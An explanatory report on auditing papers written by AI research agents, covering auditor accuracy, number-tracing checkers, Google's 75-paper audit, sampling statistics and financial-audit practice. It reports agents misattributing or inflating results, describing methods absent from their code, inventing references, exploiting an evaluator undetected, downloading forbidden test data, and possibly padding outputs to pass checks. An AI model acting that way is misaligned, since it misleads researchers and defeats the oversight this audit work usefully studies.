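| Papers with a mismatch | Papers flagged | Flagged papers that have one | Passed papers that have one |
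|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29% | 28% | 3% |
| 29% | 41% | 59% | 9% |
| 50% | 53% | 78% | 19% |

Most flags are false alarms when faults are rare, and many faulty papers pass when faults are common. The bottom row is realistic for some agents, since 72 of the 117 ResearchArena papers had at least one mismatch.

### What the auditor needs to see

Language models can find many errors from the text alone if the text contradicts itself. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, including reversed signs, percentages that added up to more than 100 and misquoted citations. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 81% of the planted errors in machine-learning papers. Most of the AI reviewers tested had false-positive rates below 10%. Results depended heavily on the model, and three leading models given the same prompt differed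 by about 50 percentage points.

The auditor in the study by Luo and colleagues did no better than chance with the paper alone, probably because faults in how an agent ran its experiments may leave no contradiction in the text. Adding the logs and code raised its F1 score, which combines the share of faults found with the share of flags that are correct, from 0.48 to 0.75. The logs helped most with poor choices of benchmark or metric and with selection by test score, because the agent makes these decisions as it works. The code helped with faulty implementations and with evaluations that differed from the paper's description. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code for agent-written papers.

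*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger improvement. Its research agent saves every query, report and version of the code in an ordered record. The researchers took 50 claims from one of the agent's projects, altered 25 to make the results look better and asked an auditor running on GPT-5.6 Sol to find the altered ones. With the full record, the auditor's average F1 score was 0.965, roughly equivalent to finding 24 of the 25 with one false alarm. With only the report, the score was 0.268, so the auditor must have missed most of the altered claims. Flagging every claim would have scored 0.67.

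How the record was organised also mattered. Auditors did worse with records from two other agents, even though these also contained the evidence. In one case, only three of six auditors noticed that a report had raised the coverage of a measurement from 44.3% to 58.7%. The summary they consulted only pointed to another file that held the true value.

Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour to find planted errors in a paper. The four who had an audit agent found an average of 3.5 errors each, while the four who had only the paper and code found 0.25. The size of this difference is very uncertain because the groups were so small.

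These tests make auditing look easier than it usually is, because each altered claim contradicted something in the record and the auditor only had to find the contradiction. But the audit agent also found a fault that nobody had planted. DiscoveryAgent had downloaded test data in an earlier round of a project, despite instructions not to. The researchers restored a version from before the download and continued with tighter restrictions.

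Auditors do less well when the code itself is wrong. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) tested an auditor on SciCode's scientific programming problems. The auditor flagged 61.7% of defective programs and 19.8% of correct ones. SciCode's own tests reject some correct solutions, so the true sensitivity may be somewhat higher.

### Tracing a number to its source

The simplest check on a reported number is to search for it in the agent's files. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, show that this check accepts almost every number. They examined papers from a benchmark in which nine agents each worked on 15 open research problems, and labelled 211 numerical results by hand. The agents' files supported 158 of them. Of the other 53, six did not appear in the files as a result, and 47 did but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run.

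In one paper, for example, the error of 0.045 reported for the proposed method was a standard deviation from another experiment. A score of 0.9992 reported for another proposed method belonged to the baseline, and one agent reported the result from a single seed as an average over three seeds. Searching for the reported number catches none of these errors. In the two samples that Alfaqeeh and colleagues used, this kind of search accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported claims.

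They therefore wrote a checker that tests whether a number comes from the right place. It uses no language model and works in four steps:

1. It extracts each number from the paper together with the surrounding words, or the row label, column header and caption if the number is in a table.
2. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the same value.
3. It scores each entry by how many words its label shares with the words around the claim.
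4. It repeats the search with ten slightly altered values, called decoys. It certifies the claim only if the score is high enough and the real value beats every decoy.

For example, one paper reports a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749. The checker found 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits" and certified the claim. Another paper reports a result of 0.1000, which appears 24 times in the agent's files. The best match was a training setting, so the checker did not certify the result.

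The checker certified 85 of the 211 claims, and 78 of these were correct. But 80 of the 126 claims it did not certify were also supported. A certificate is therefore good evidence that a number comes from the stated experiment, but the lack of one is no reason to call the number false. The checker can miss a supported claim when a sentence with several numbers dilutes the matching words, or when a table of similar results makes a decoy look as plausible as the real value. After correcting for the extra certified claims in the sample, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that the checker certifies only about 23% of all claims.

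Claude Opus 5.5, a language model given the same evidence as the human labellers, accepted more of the supported claims than the deterministic checker did (95%), but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported claims, compared with the checker's seven. On a subset of 129 claims not used for tuning, both methods accepted 52, of which 51 were correct. It is sensible to accept a number's source when both methods accept it and to send the rest to a person.

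Verdicts on whole papers also depend on the auditor. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 papers with a different model and software, 12 passed the integrity test, compared with six under the benchmark's official judge.

### Google's audit of 75 papers

Researchers at Google Cloud combined several of these checks in their Chain-of-Evidence audit. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, applied it to 75 papers, 15 from each of five research agents. The papers concern five problems in computer systems, such as scheduling database transactions. The audit has four parts:

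- Score verification runs the submitted program on the official evaluator and compares the result with the paper. It allows a difference of 1%, or more if the evaluator's own results vary.
- A search for specification violations has language models look for code that exploits the evaluator or otherwise breaks the rules of the task.
- Reference verification looks up every cited work in academic databases.
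- Method-code alignment has language models judge whether the paper describes the algorithm in the code.

Score verification involves a rerun, but on these tasks the rerun doesn't train a model. Meng and colleagues left out one of the five problems because its score depends on hardware speed.

| System | Score verified | No rule violation | Invented references | Method matches code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
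| The AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 5 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 15 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 15 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 14 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 15 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

Some failures are serious. The AI Scientist-v2 reported a score of 25.39 for a program that scored 22.79, because it had taken the higher number from a separate experiment. AutoResearchClaw reported a score of about 1.5 million on a scale from 0 to 1. In another of its papers, the reported score was within 3% of the rerun's, but the code contained none of the three techniques the paper described. Other failures are less clear-cut. Several of AutoResearchClaw's programs crashed because a file was missing, and some scores differed slightly because of random variation.

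ScientistOne did best in the audit, but the same team built both. The team designed ScientistOne to pass checks like these, and one of its components compares each claim with its evidence before the paper is finished. The team also had to adapt the other four systems to the tasks. The AI Scientist-v2 fitted the tasks so badly that the team advises against comparing it with the others on rule violations or method-code alignment.

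The audit also missed a fault in ScientistOne's own work. In papers by three systems, programs for a task about arranging tables raised their scores by rearranging values within rows in a way that the evaluator failed to detect. Five language-model judges examined each program, and a violation counted only if at least three flagged it. AI-Researcher's violation was counted, but only two judges flagged DeepScientist's program and one flagged ScientistOne's. Counting all three violations would lower DeepScientist and ScientistOne to 14 of 15 each.

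A majority vote is a poor rule for finding faults that most judges overlook. If each of five judges independently has a 40% chance of noticing a fault, at least three will notice it only 32% of the time, but at least one will notice it 92% of the time. Acting on a single flag also produces more false alarms. If each judge independently has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a sound program, at least one of the five will flag it 23% of the time. A single flag may still be enough reason to look more closely at a program.

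Meng and colleagues had people confirm every reported failure in the first three checks, but they did not measure how many faults the audit missed. They report that ScientistOne's one misaligned paper described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" although the code was a simple routing heuristic. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), Google's blog post about the work, uses the same phrase as an example of what the competing systems did.

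### What a first-pass check costs

Few developers of these auditors publish a price. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) gives one for a related job, checking benchmark tasks for faults without running them. With Claude Opus 4.7, the average was $0.60 per task, and benchmark averages ranged from $0.40 to $0.80. Caching lowers the price because the auditor rereads hundreds of thousands of tokens at a tenth of the normal rate. In the experiment by Zubeldia and colleagues, a text-only review by a hosted model cost $0.34 to $2.41 per paper.

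Auditing a whole repository takes more work than auditing one benchmark task. In the last row of the table, we assume that it costs ten times as much.

| Check | Price | r for a $1,120 paper | r for a $15 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static audit of one benchmark task | $0.60 | 0.0005 | 0.04 |
| Review of the text | $0.34–2.41 | 0.0003–0.002 | 0.02–0.16 |
| Static audit of a repository (assumed) | $6 | 0.005 | 0.4 |

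Even the $6 audit costs almost nothing compared with the research for an average FARS paper, but it can cost more than the research for the cheapest papers. NanoResearch reduced its cost to $1.43 per topic, so the most expensive text review would cost 1.7 times as much as the research.

Following up on flags can cost more than the audit. ReAgent flagged 39 of 96 repositories. If a person spent an hour on each flagged repository at $75 an hour, the follow-up would cost about $30 per repository audited, five times the assumed price of the audit. About 40% of that would be spent on false alarms.

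### Faults that leave no trace in the files

A claim can pass all these checks and still be wrong. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment may be flawed even when a repository matches its report, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues make the same point about certified numbers. ScientistOne's papers did very well in the integrity audit, but an automated reviewer accepted only six of the 15. Across all five systems, the reviewer's most frequent complaints included missing comparisons with published baselines.

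The files can still show that the evidence is thin, because an auditor can count the baseline settings, seeds and datasets the agent used. Thin evidence is a good reason to choose a paper for a deep check, but the auditor can't tell from the files how the missing runs would have turned out.

ReAgent's 82% sensitivity therefore applies only to mismatches between text and code. If half of all papers have a weak baseline, and these papers are no more likely than others to have a mismatch, then about half of the papers that pass will have a weak baseline. A checker who runs deep checks only on flagged papers would never find out how many of the passing papers have this problem.

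## How many random checks are enough

In a random audit, the checker selects papers for deep checks at random, including papers that passed a first-pass check, and each paper has a known probability of selection. Because the selection doesn't depend on suspicion, even a small sample can support conclusions about the unchecked papers. The right sample size depends on what the checker wants to learn.

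### The chance of finding at least one error

Suppose a share p of papers contain an error and a deep check always finds it. A randomly chosen paper is sound with probability 1 − p, and n such papers are all sound with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a quarter of the papers are faulty, 17 checks find at least one error 99% of the time. If 5% are faulty, it takes 90 checks.

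| Share of faulty papers | Checks for a 50% chance | Checks for a 90% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |

The formula treats the supply of papers as unlimited. In a fixed collection, the checker never picks the same paper twice, which slightly raises the chance of finding an error. But rare errors are still hard to find. If one paper in a collection of 166 is faulty, ten checks have a 6% chance (10/166) of including it, and even 83 checks miss it half the time.

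### What a clean sample rules out

A checker who finds no errors in n random checks can put a limit on how common errors are, but can't rule them out. If a share p of papers is faulty, the chance that all n checks come back clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Missing data as data* attributes this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 30 clean checks, up to about 10% of papers could still be faulty, and after 100, up to about 3%.

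*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a medical guide, recommends the rule for samples larger than 30. For ten clean checks, the rule gives a limit of 30%, while the exact limit is 26%. The rule also applies only to 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula for other levels, which replaces the 3 with about 4.6 at 99%.

A clean sample is stronger evidence when it covers much of the collection. If 83 papers are drawn at random from 166 and all pass, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3.6% faulty, or six papers. An exact calculation lowers the limit to four, because if five papers were faulty, a random half of the collection would miss all of them only 3% of the time.

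### Finding one error, estimating the rate and finding them all

Suppose 28% of all 166 FARS papers are flawed, in line with the reviews reported in *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The number of checks needed then depends greatly on what the checks are for.

| Aim | Papers to check | Share of the collection |
|---|---|---|
| Find at least one flawed paper, with a 96% chance | 10 | 6% |
| Estimate the flawed share to within 10 points | 53 | 32% |
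| Estimate the flawed share to within 5 points | 108 | 65% |
| Find every flawed paper | 166 | 100% |

Ten checks will almost certainly show that there is a problem, but not how large it is. If three of the ten papers are flawed, the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

For an estimate, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With p at 28%, a margin of 5 points requires about 310 checks, which is more than the number of papers. The formula again assumes an unlimited supply. For a collection of N papers, the corrected number is

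310 / (1 + 309/N),

which is about 108 when N is 166. For 10,000 papers it is only about 300, or 3% of the collection. Estimating an error rate therefore gets much cheaper per paper as agents write more.

Random sampling doesn't reduce the number of checks needed to find every flawed paper. After 165 checks, the last paper still has a 28% chance of being flawed. A reader who intends to rely on a particular paper needs that paper checked, since an estimate for the whole collection doesn't identify the flawed ones.

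The checker also has to decide in advance what to do with papers that can't be checked, because replacing them with easier ones without saying so hides how uncertain the error rate is. Shen and colleagues warn that their error rate applies only to the repositories they could audit. Across all 188, the share with a mismatch could be anywhere from 15% to 64%.

### The predictive value of a pass

Sampling is also useful within a single paper, when a checker has time for only a few of its claims. Bańka and Chudziak (*More Claims, Less Evidence*, 2026) calculate how much a reader should trust the whole output if every sampled claim holds up. They intended their model for summaries and reports in digital libraries, but it fits any text made up of checkable claims.

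Let N be the number of claims, f the number of false ones and n the number checked. The checker picks claims at random without repeats, and the output passes if none of them is false. The probability of this is

q = C(N − f, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This hypergeometric formula divides the number of samples that avoid every false claim by the number of all possible samples. With 40 claims, of which two are false, and five checks, 501,942 of the 658,008 possible samples contain no false claim. The output therefore passes 76% of the time.

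The predictive value of a pass is the probability that the whole output is reliable, given that the sampled part showed no error. Here "reliable" means that the output contains no false claims at all. If g is the probability that it was reliable before the check, Bayes' rule gives

g / (g + (1 − g) × q).

In a hypothetical set of 200 outputs with 40 claims each, half are reliable and each of the others contains two false claims. If a reader checks five random claims in each output, all 100 reliable outputs pass, but so do about 76 of the others. A pass therefore raises the probability that an output is reliable from 50% to only 57%. If 72% of outputs were reliable to begin with, as the FARS figure might suggest, a pass would raise the probability to 77%.

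Adding true claims makes a pass less informative. The table shows this with the number of false claims fixed at two and the number of checks at five, assuming that half the outputs are reliable.

| Claims in the output | Unreliable outputs that pass | All outputs that pass | Predictive value of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 61% | 82% |
| 20 | 55% | 78% | 64% |
| 40 | 76% | 88% | 57% |
| 80 | 88% | 94% | 53% |

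An agent could improve its pass rate by adding dozens of trivial but true statements. Bańka and Chudziak suggest limiting output length or increasing the number of checks in proportion to it. A checker could also give the most important claims a higher chance of selection, much as financial auditors do with large sums.

Padding has little effect if longer outputs contain proportionally more errors. When a fifth of the claims in unreliable outputs were false, the predictive value fell only from 82% to 76% as the number of claims rose from 10 to 80. The hardest case is a paper that is mostly right but contains one or two serious mistakes.

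Bańka and Chudziak tested these predictions on FEVEROUS and FEVER, two collections of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by evidence. For each combination of number of claims, number of false claims and number of checks, they assembled 1,000 reliable and 1,000 unreliable sets of claims and simulated 20 audits of each set. With two false claims and five checks on FEVEROUS, the share of unreliable sets that passed rose from 22.0% at 10 claims to 88.0% at 80, almost exactly as the formula predicts. The results on FEVER were nearly the same. In sets of 80 claims with five false ones, increasing the checks from three to ten raised the predictive value from 55% to 67%.

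The close match is expected, because the simulation used the labels as a perfect checker and drew claims at random, as the formula assumes. The match confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how errors are distributed in papers that agents actually write.

A reader can also use the formula in reverse to find how many checks are needed. A reader who gains V by accepting a reliable output and loses L by accepting an unreliable one should accept only if the predictive value is at least L/(V + L). If the loss is four times the gain, this threshold is 80%. If half the outputs are reliable and each unreliable one contains two false claims, reaching 80% takes five checks for an output of 10 claims and 40 checks for an output of 80. Reaching 90% takes seven checks for the smaller output and 53 for the larger.

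For long outputs, Bańka and Chudziak approximate the number of checks as n ≈ (N/f) × ln(1/q), which grows in proportion to the output's length. This formula overestimates the number needed when the sample covers much of the output, giving 55 checks instead of 40 in the 80-claim case.

All these results assume that the checker never makes a mistake, that every claim is equally likely to be picked, and that errors are unrelated to one another. A good reviewer may do better than random selection. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer looked for planted errors in drafts based on company accounts. With a single lookup, it picked the faulty line 32% of the time, compared with 15% for a random choice. But it made about seven fewer lookups per draft when the experimenter told it that the error rate was 3% instead of the true 30%. Setting the number of checks in advance avoids this problem.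 Checks chosen by judgment also can't provide a simple estimate of the error rate, because the reviewer looks where errors seem likely.

### Two proposals for auditing AI research

Two proposals from 2026 use the same detection formula, although neither samples papers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that auditors sample research contributions inside AI companies, such as completed experiments, new datasets or changes to a training recipe. The people responsible for a sampled contribution have to explain it in a meeting without help from AI. If they don't understand it well enough, the contribution fails and the company has to pause any release that depends on it.

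Their table of audit numbers covers failure rates of 5%, 10% and 25% and matches the first three rows of the table above. At a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits a quarter have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. With the suggested limit of ninety minutes per meeting, those audits take at most about 26 hours of meetings, plus preparation. At a failure rate of 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits and up to 135 hours of meetings, plus preparation.

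Seventeen audits are enough to signal a problem but give only a rough estimate of the failure rate, with a margin of about 21 percentage points either way. The table also applies only to random selection, while the proposal lets auditors choose many contributions by importance or by signs of weak human review. Bodkin and colleagues therefore recommend selecting some at random, and auditors may not cancel those audits after a preliminary look. A pass means somebody understands the work, but the result could still be wrong.

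*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents the Discovery Certification Protocol, which audits high scores that AI agents reach after running experiments. Auditors sample new attempts to test whether a similar agent could have reached the same score without the experiments. They give fresh "challenger" agents the same starting information, tools and budget as the first agent, along with any web pages it read, but withhold its experimental history and any new measurements. One complete attempt by a challenger is an episode, and a single valid success refutes the claim that the experiments were needed.

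If all n episodes fail, the upper limit on a challenger's chance of success is 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the permitted risk of error. Ning and colleagues set α at 1% and required a limit of at most 5%. Meeting that requirement takes 90 failures, as in the table for a 5% error share and a 99% chance of detection. They planned 96 episodes, which gives a limit of 4.68%. With α at 5%, 59 failures would have been enough, in line with the rule of three.

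The protocol can still miss a rare success. If each challenger has a 1% chance of reaching the score, at least one of 96 challengers will succeed only 62% of the time. In two audits using real data, on yacht design and radar signals, none of the 96 challengers succeeded. In a development test on a packing problem, one challenger refuted the claim by finding two solutions that met the target.

These audits were inexpensive. One took 419 model sessions and cost $54, and another took 504 and cost $61, including the original run and all control experiments. The 4.68% limit applies only to the model, instructions and budget used in the audit. All 96 challengers in the yacht audit used the same model and starting materials, so a different model might succeed easily. The limit also doesn't measure what share of an agent's papers are wrong.

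### Errors with a common cause

Suppose eight of 166 papers are wrong because they share a faulty evaluation script. A random sample of ten papers has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them, the same as if the eight had unrelated mistakes. But finding the script is more useful than finding an isolated mistake, because the checker can then search the other papers' code for it and find the rest without running new experiments.

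Shared errors reduce the value of a sample when the checker takes several claims from each paper. Suppose 5% of claims are false and the checker tests five claims in each of ten papers. If the errors are independent, the 50 checks have a 92% chance of finding at least one error. If each paper's claims are either all true or all false, the extra checks within a paper add nothing, and the chance drops to 40%, the same as for ten independent checks.

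Most cases lie in between. If the checker takes m claims per paper and errors within a paper have a correlation of ρ, the sample estimates the error rate about as well as a smaller number of independent checks, equal to the total number of checks divided by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, the 50 checks are equivalent to about 17 independent ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues allowed for this correlation in their study of misattributed numbers by resampling whole papers instead of individual claims when they calculated their margins of error.

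Errors within a single paper can be easier to detect when they share a cause. If a faulty script makes 20 of 40 claims false, a random sample of five claims misses them all only 2% of the time, compared with 76% when two claims are false. The checker must use a different script to catch these errors, since rerunning the original repeats its mistakes.

### Checkers that miss errors or raise false alarms

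If a check finds an error with probability s, the chance of finding at least one in n checks becomes

1 − (1 − s × p)^n.

ReAgent's static stage has a sensitivity of 82%. At that sensitivity, a 99% chance of finding at least one mismatch takes 21 checks instead of 17 when a quarter of papers have one, and 110 instead of 90 when 5% do. The rule of three becomes 3/(s × n), where s is the sensitivity and n is the number of audits, so 90 clean audits put the upper limit on the mismatch rate at 4.1% instead of 3.3%.

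The correction assumes that every error is equally likely to be found, but *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* suggests otherwise. In this 2026 test, every AI system missed the same seven of 100 planted errors, and all of them struggled with errors of omission. If a collection contained only errors of those kinds, its papers would pass every time, and running the same checker on more of them would lower the calculated limit without making it more accurate.

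False alarms can be even more disruptive. At ReAgent's false-alarm rate of 24%, a sample of ten sound repositories would produce at least one flag 93% of the time. Finding at least one flag in a sample is therefore very weak evidence of an error until someone confirms it.

An estimate of the error rate needs a correction for both kinds of mistake:

error share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate).

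If ReAgent flagged 40% of papers, the estimated share with a mismatch would be (0.40 − 0.24) / (0.82 − 0.24), or about 28%. This correction magnifies random variation in the number of flags, so even an audit of all 166 papers would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, assuming that ReAgent's mistakes on different papers are independent and that its error rates are known exactly. A perfect checker could achieve a slightly smaller margin with 53 papers.

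## What financial auditors do: risk assessment and sampling by value

A simple random audit gives every paper the same chance of selection, although a false claim in one paper may do far more damage than a false claim in another. Financial auditors have the same problem, since a large company's accounts can contain millions of entries, for anything from postage to a factory. They must judge whether the accounts contain material misstatements, which are errors large enough to mislead an investor. Auditors therefore estimate where such errors are likely and often select entries with probability proportional to their monetary value.

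### The audit risk model

In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies, sets the rules on sampling in *AS 2315*. It accepts the uncertainty of sampling because examining everything is rarely worth the cost. The international equivalent is ISA 530. In the UK version, issued by the FRC, the country's audit regulator, a sample counts as statistical only if the auditor selects items at random and uses probability theory to evaluate the results. Auditors may also sample by judgment, but the PCAOB expects such samples to be about as large as statistical ones, or larger.

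An appendix to AS 2315 relates the size of the sample to the auditor's other evidence. In its usual short form, the model is

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk.

Inherent risk is the chance that an account would contain a material misstatement if the company had no internal checks. Control risk is the chance that those checks, such as a second signature on large payments, fail to prevent or catch it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it too.

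The auditor chooses an acceptable audit risk, estimates inherent risk and control risk, and solves for detection risk. Suppose the audit risk is 5%, inherent risk is 100% and the company's controls would miss half of all material misstatements. The allowable detection risk is then 0.05 / (1 × 0.5), or 10%. The PCAOB divides detection risk into two factors, one for tests of individual entries and one for other procedures, such as comparing recorded sales with deliveries. If those other procedures would miss half of the remaining misstatements, the allowable risk for the entry tests rises to 20%.

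ISA 330, the international standard on responding to risk, requires auditors to do some direct testing of every material type of transaction and balance, even when they estimate the risk is low.

### What goes wrong when auditors multiply risks

The PCAOB warns that the audit risk model leaves out some relevant factors. The model also treats the risks as independent, which they may not be. Suppose that half of all companies are well run, and that their controls and the auditor's comparisons each miss 10% of misstatements. In the other half, managers hide the truth, and each safeguard misses 90%. Each safeguard misses 50% on average, so the model puts the chance that both miss a misstatement at 25%. The true figure is (0.01 + 0.81) / 2, or 41%. An auditor aiming for an audit risk of 5% would allow a detection risk of 20% for the entry tests, but the actual audit risk would be 8.2%.

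Audit risk is the share of all audits that end in a missed material misstatement, and it is easy to confuse with the chance that approved accounts are wrong. In the example with a 10% detection risk, 50 of every 100 sets of accounts still contain a material misstatement when the auditor arrives. The auditor misses five of these, so audit risk is 5%. But the auditor approves those five along with the 50 sound sets, so 5 of the 55 approved sets (9%) are wrong, and the predictive value of a pass is 91%.

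The PCAOB's appendix also assumes that auditors almost never miss an error in an entry they examine. The main text of AS 2315 acknowledges that they can. A clean sample is weaker evidence when errors can be missed, and the same is true when an imperfect checker audits papers.

### Monetary unit sampling, step by step

Monetary unit sampling selects individual currency units instead of invoices. Ciferi's *How to Design an Audit Sampling Plan* explains that, when the unit is one euro, an invoice for €100,000 has 100,000 chances of selection and one for €500 has 500. IAASA's auditing standard *ISA (Ireland) 530, Audit Sampling* (2022) covers this kind of value-weighted selection in an appendix.

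Suppose a company's records show that customers owe it $10 million, and the auditor wants to test whether this figure is too high.

1. The auditor fixes the tolerable misstatement, the largest total error that would be acceptable in the account. Here it is $500,000.
2. The auditor computes the sampling interval. For 95% confidence and no expected errors, the factor is 3.0, the same 3 as in the rule of three. Dividing $500,000 by 3.0 gives an interval of about $166,667, and the account contains 60 such intervals.
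3. The auditor draws the units by listing the invoices with a running total, choosing a random dollar in the first interval and then taking every 166,667th dollar after it.
4. The auditor examines the whole invoice behind each selected dollar. An invoice larger than the interval can't fall between two selected dollars, so the auditor is certain to test it.
5. The auditor projects any errors onto the rest of the account.
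6. The auditor computes an upper limit for the total overstatement and compares it with the tolerable amount.

The table shows the start of such a list when the first selected dollar is number 40,000.

| Invoice | Recorded value | Running total | Selected dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $30,000 | $30,000 | None |
| B | $25,000 | $55,000 | 40,000 |
| C | $100,000 | $155,000 | None |
| D | $400,000 | $555,000 | 206,667; 373,333; 540,000 |
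| E | $8,000 | $563,000 | None |

Invoice D contains three selected dollars, but the auditor needs to examine it only once, so checking 60 selected dollars can require examining far fewer than 60 invoices.

If all the invoices are correct, the upper limit is 3.0 × $166,667, or $500,000, and the account just passes. Suppose instead that the customer behind invoice B owes only $20,000, so the invoice is overstated by 20%. Because invoice B represents a whole interval, the auditor projects an error of 20% × $166,667, or about $33,333. For an invoice larger than the interval, such as D, the auditor would add only the actual error, because the invoice represents only itself.

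The upper limit rises by more than the projected error, because one error in the sample makes it more likely that others went unseen. At 95% confidence, the factor is about 3.0 for no errors and 4.75 for one complete error. An invoice that is 20% too high adds a fifth of the difference:

$166,667 × (3.0 + 0.20 × 1.75) = $558,333.

This limit exceeds the tolerable $500,000, so a single $5,000 error makes the account fail. The auditor then has to do more work or persuade the company to investigate. Correcting invoice B alone would not help much, because most of the limit allows for possible errors in invoices that nobody examined. With the same error, a sample of 67 would have lowered the limit to exactly $500,000, so an auditor who expects a few errors should plan a larger sample from the start.

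### What other evidence saves

The factor is lower when the auditor can accept a higher detection risk. The table applies the PCAOB's model to the same account, with an audit risk of 5% and an inherent risk of 100%.

| Control risk | Risk that other procedures miss the error | Allowed risk for entry tests | Factor | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 5% | 3.0 | 60 |
| 50% | 100% | 10% | 2.3 | 47 |
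| 50% | 50% | 20% | 1.6 | 33 |
| 50% | 30% | 33% | 1.1 | 22 |
| 10% | 100% | 50% | 0.7 | 14 |

The auditor must also test the controls before relying on them. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor examines 60 cases in which a control should have operated and can tolerate a failure rate of 5%. If the control worked every time, the auditor may rely on it, but two or more failures are too many. The PCAOB doesn't say what to conclude from a single failure, which would put the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 7.7%.

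Examining 60 cases of a control to save 13 entry tests makes sense only if the control tests take much less work or the same control protects several accounts. Both could be true in machine learning. A program can confirm within seconds that an agent saved its logs, whereas a deep check needs new training runs. Every paper from one research platform may also rely on the same logging system.

### What PCAOB inspections find

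Each year the PCAOB inspects some completed audits. The best-known measure is the share with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. At the four largest firms, this share rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024 (Thomson Reuters, *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*, 2025). The average for all inspected firms was higher, at 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. In 2025 the share fell to 8% at the four largest firms, while it was 34% at BDO and 33% at Grant Thornton, the next two largest (Flook, *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, 2026).

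Inspectors choose most audits by risk and a smaller number at random. In 2025 they reviewed 64 audits at each of the four firms. They selected 48 by risk and 12 at random, and a special team chose the other four to examine current topics such as outsourced audit work. The next table comes from four reports the PCAOB published in 2026: *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP*, *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP*, *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* and *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP*.

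| Firm | Deficient audits, 2023 | Of these, selected by risk | Deficient audits, 2025 | Of these, selected by risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 12 of 56 | 9 | 3 of 64 | 3 |
| Ernst & Young | 22 of 59 | 19 | 3 of 64 | 3 |
| KPMG | 15 of 58 | 11 | 8 of 64 | 8 |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers | 10 of 57 | 8 | 6 of 64 | 5 |
| Total | 59 of 230 | 47 | 20 of 256 | 19 |

In 2025 inspectors found deficiencies in 19 of the 192 audits they selected by risk (9.9%), but in only one of the other 64 (1.6%). If the selection method made no difference, there would be about a 2% chance of finding so few among the other 64. The gap was smaller in 2023, at 27% against 20%, and could easily have been due to chance. Inspectors also tend to examine the riskier parts of each audit, so these figures don't measure the quality of all a firm's work.

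There are too few random selections to estimate one firm's deficiency rate precisely. Even if twelve randomly selected audits are all clean, the 95% upper limit on the firm's share of deficient audits is 22%. Pooling all 48 random audits from 2025 lowers the limit to about 6% if the special team produced the sixth case at PricewaterhouseCoopers, or about 10% if the random selections did. The PCAOB says it uses random selection to add unpredictability, and warns that the audits it chooses are not a representative sample.

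Relying on untested controls can lead an auditor to examine too few items. In one audit, Deloitte had not tested any controls over the prices that a consumer-goods company used to record some of its revenue, but it relied on controls when planning how many revenue items to examine. The PCAOB judged one of its samples too small. In the example above, an auditor who wrongly assumed a control risk of 50% would test 47 items instead of 60, and the audit risk would be 10% instead of 5%.

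A deficient audit doesn't necessarily mean the accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) counts one restatement resulting from the 312 audits reviewed in 2025. This is only weak evidence that the other accounts were right. The Center represents the audit industry, and the inspectors, who had no direct access to the companies' books, often couldn't tell whether a misstatement existed.

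The fall to 8% could also reflect a change in the inspectors. The SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, cut the regulator's budget and replaced all but one of its board members. According to *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, earlier trends would have predicted 14% to 17%. The post raises the possibility that the board or the SEC removed findings before publication, but admits that this is speculation. Ernst & Young, whose rate fell from 28% to 5%, told CFO Dive that its investment in technology was one cause.

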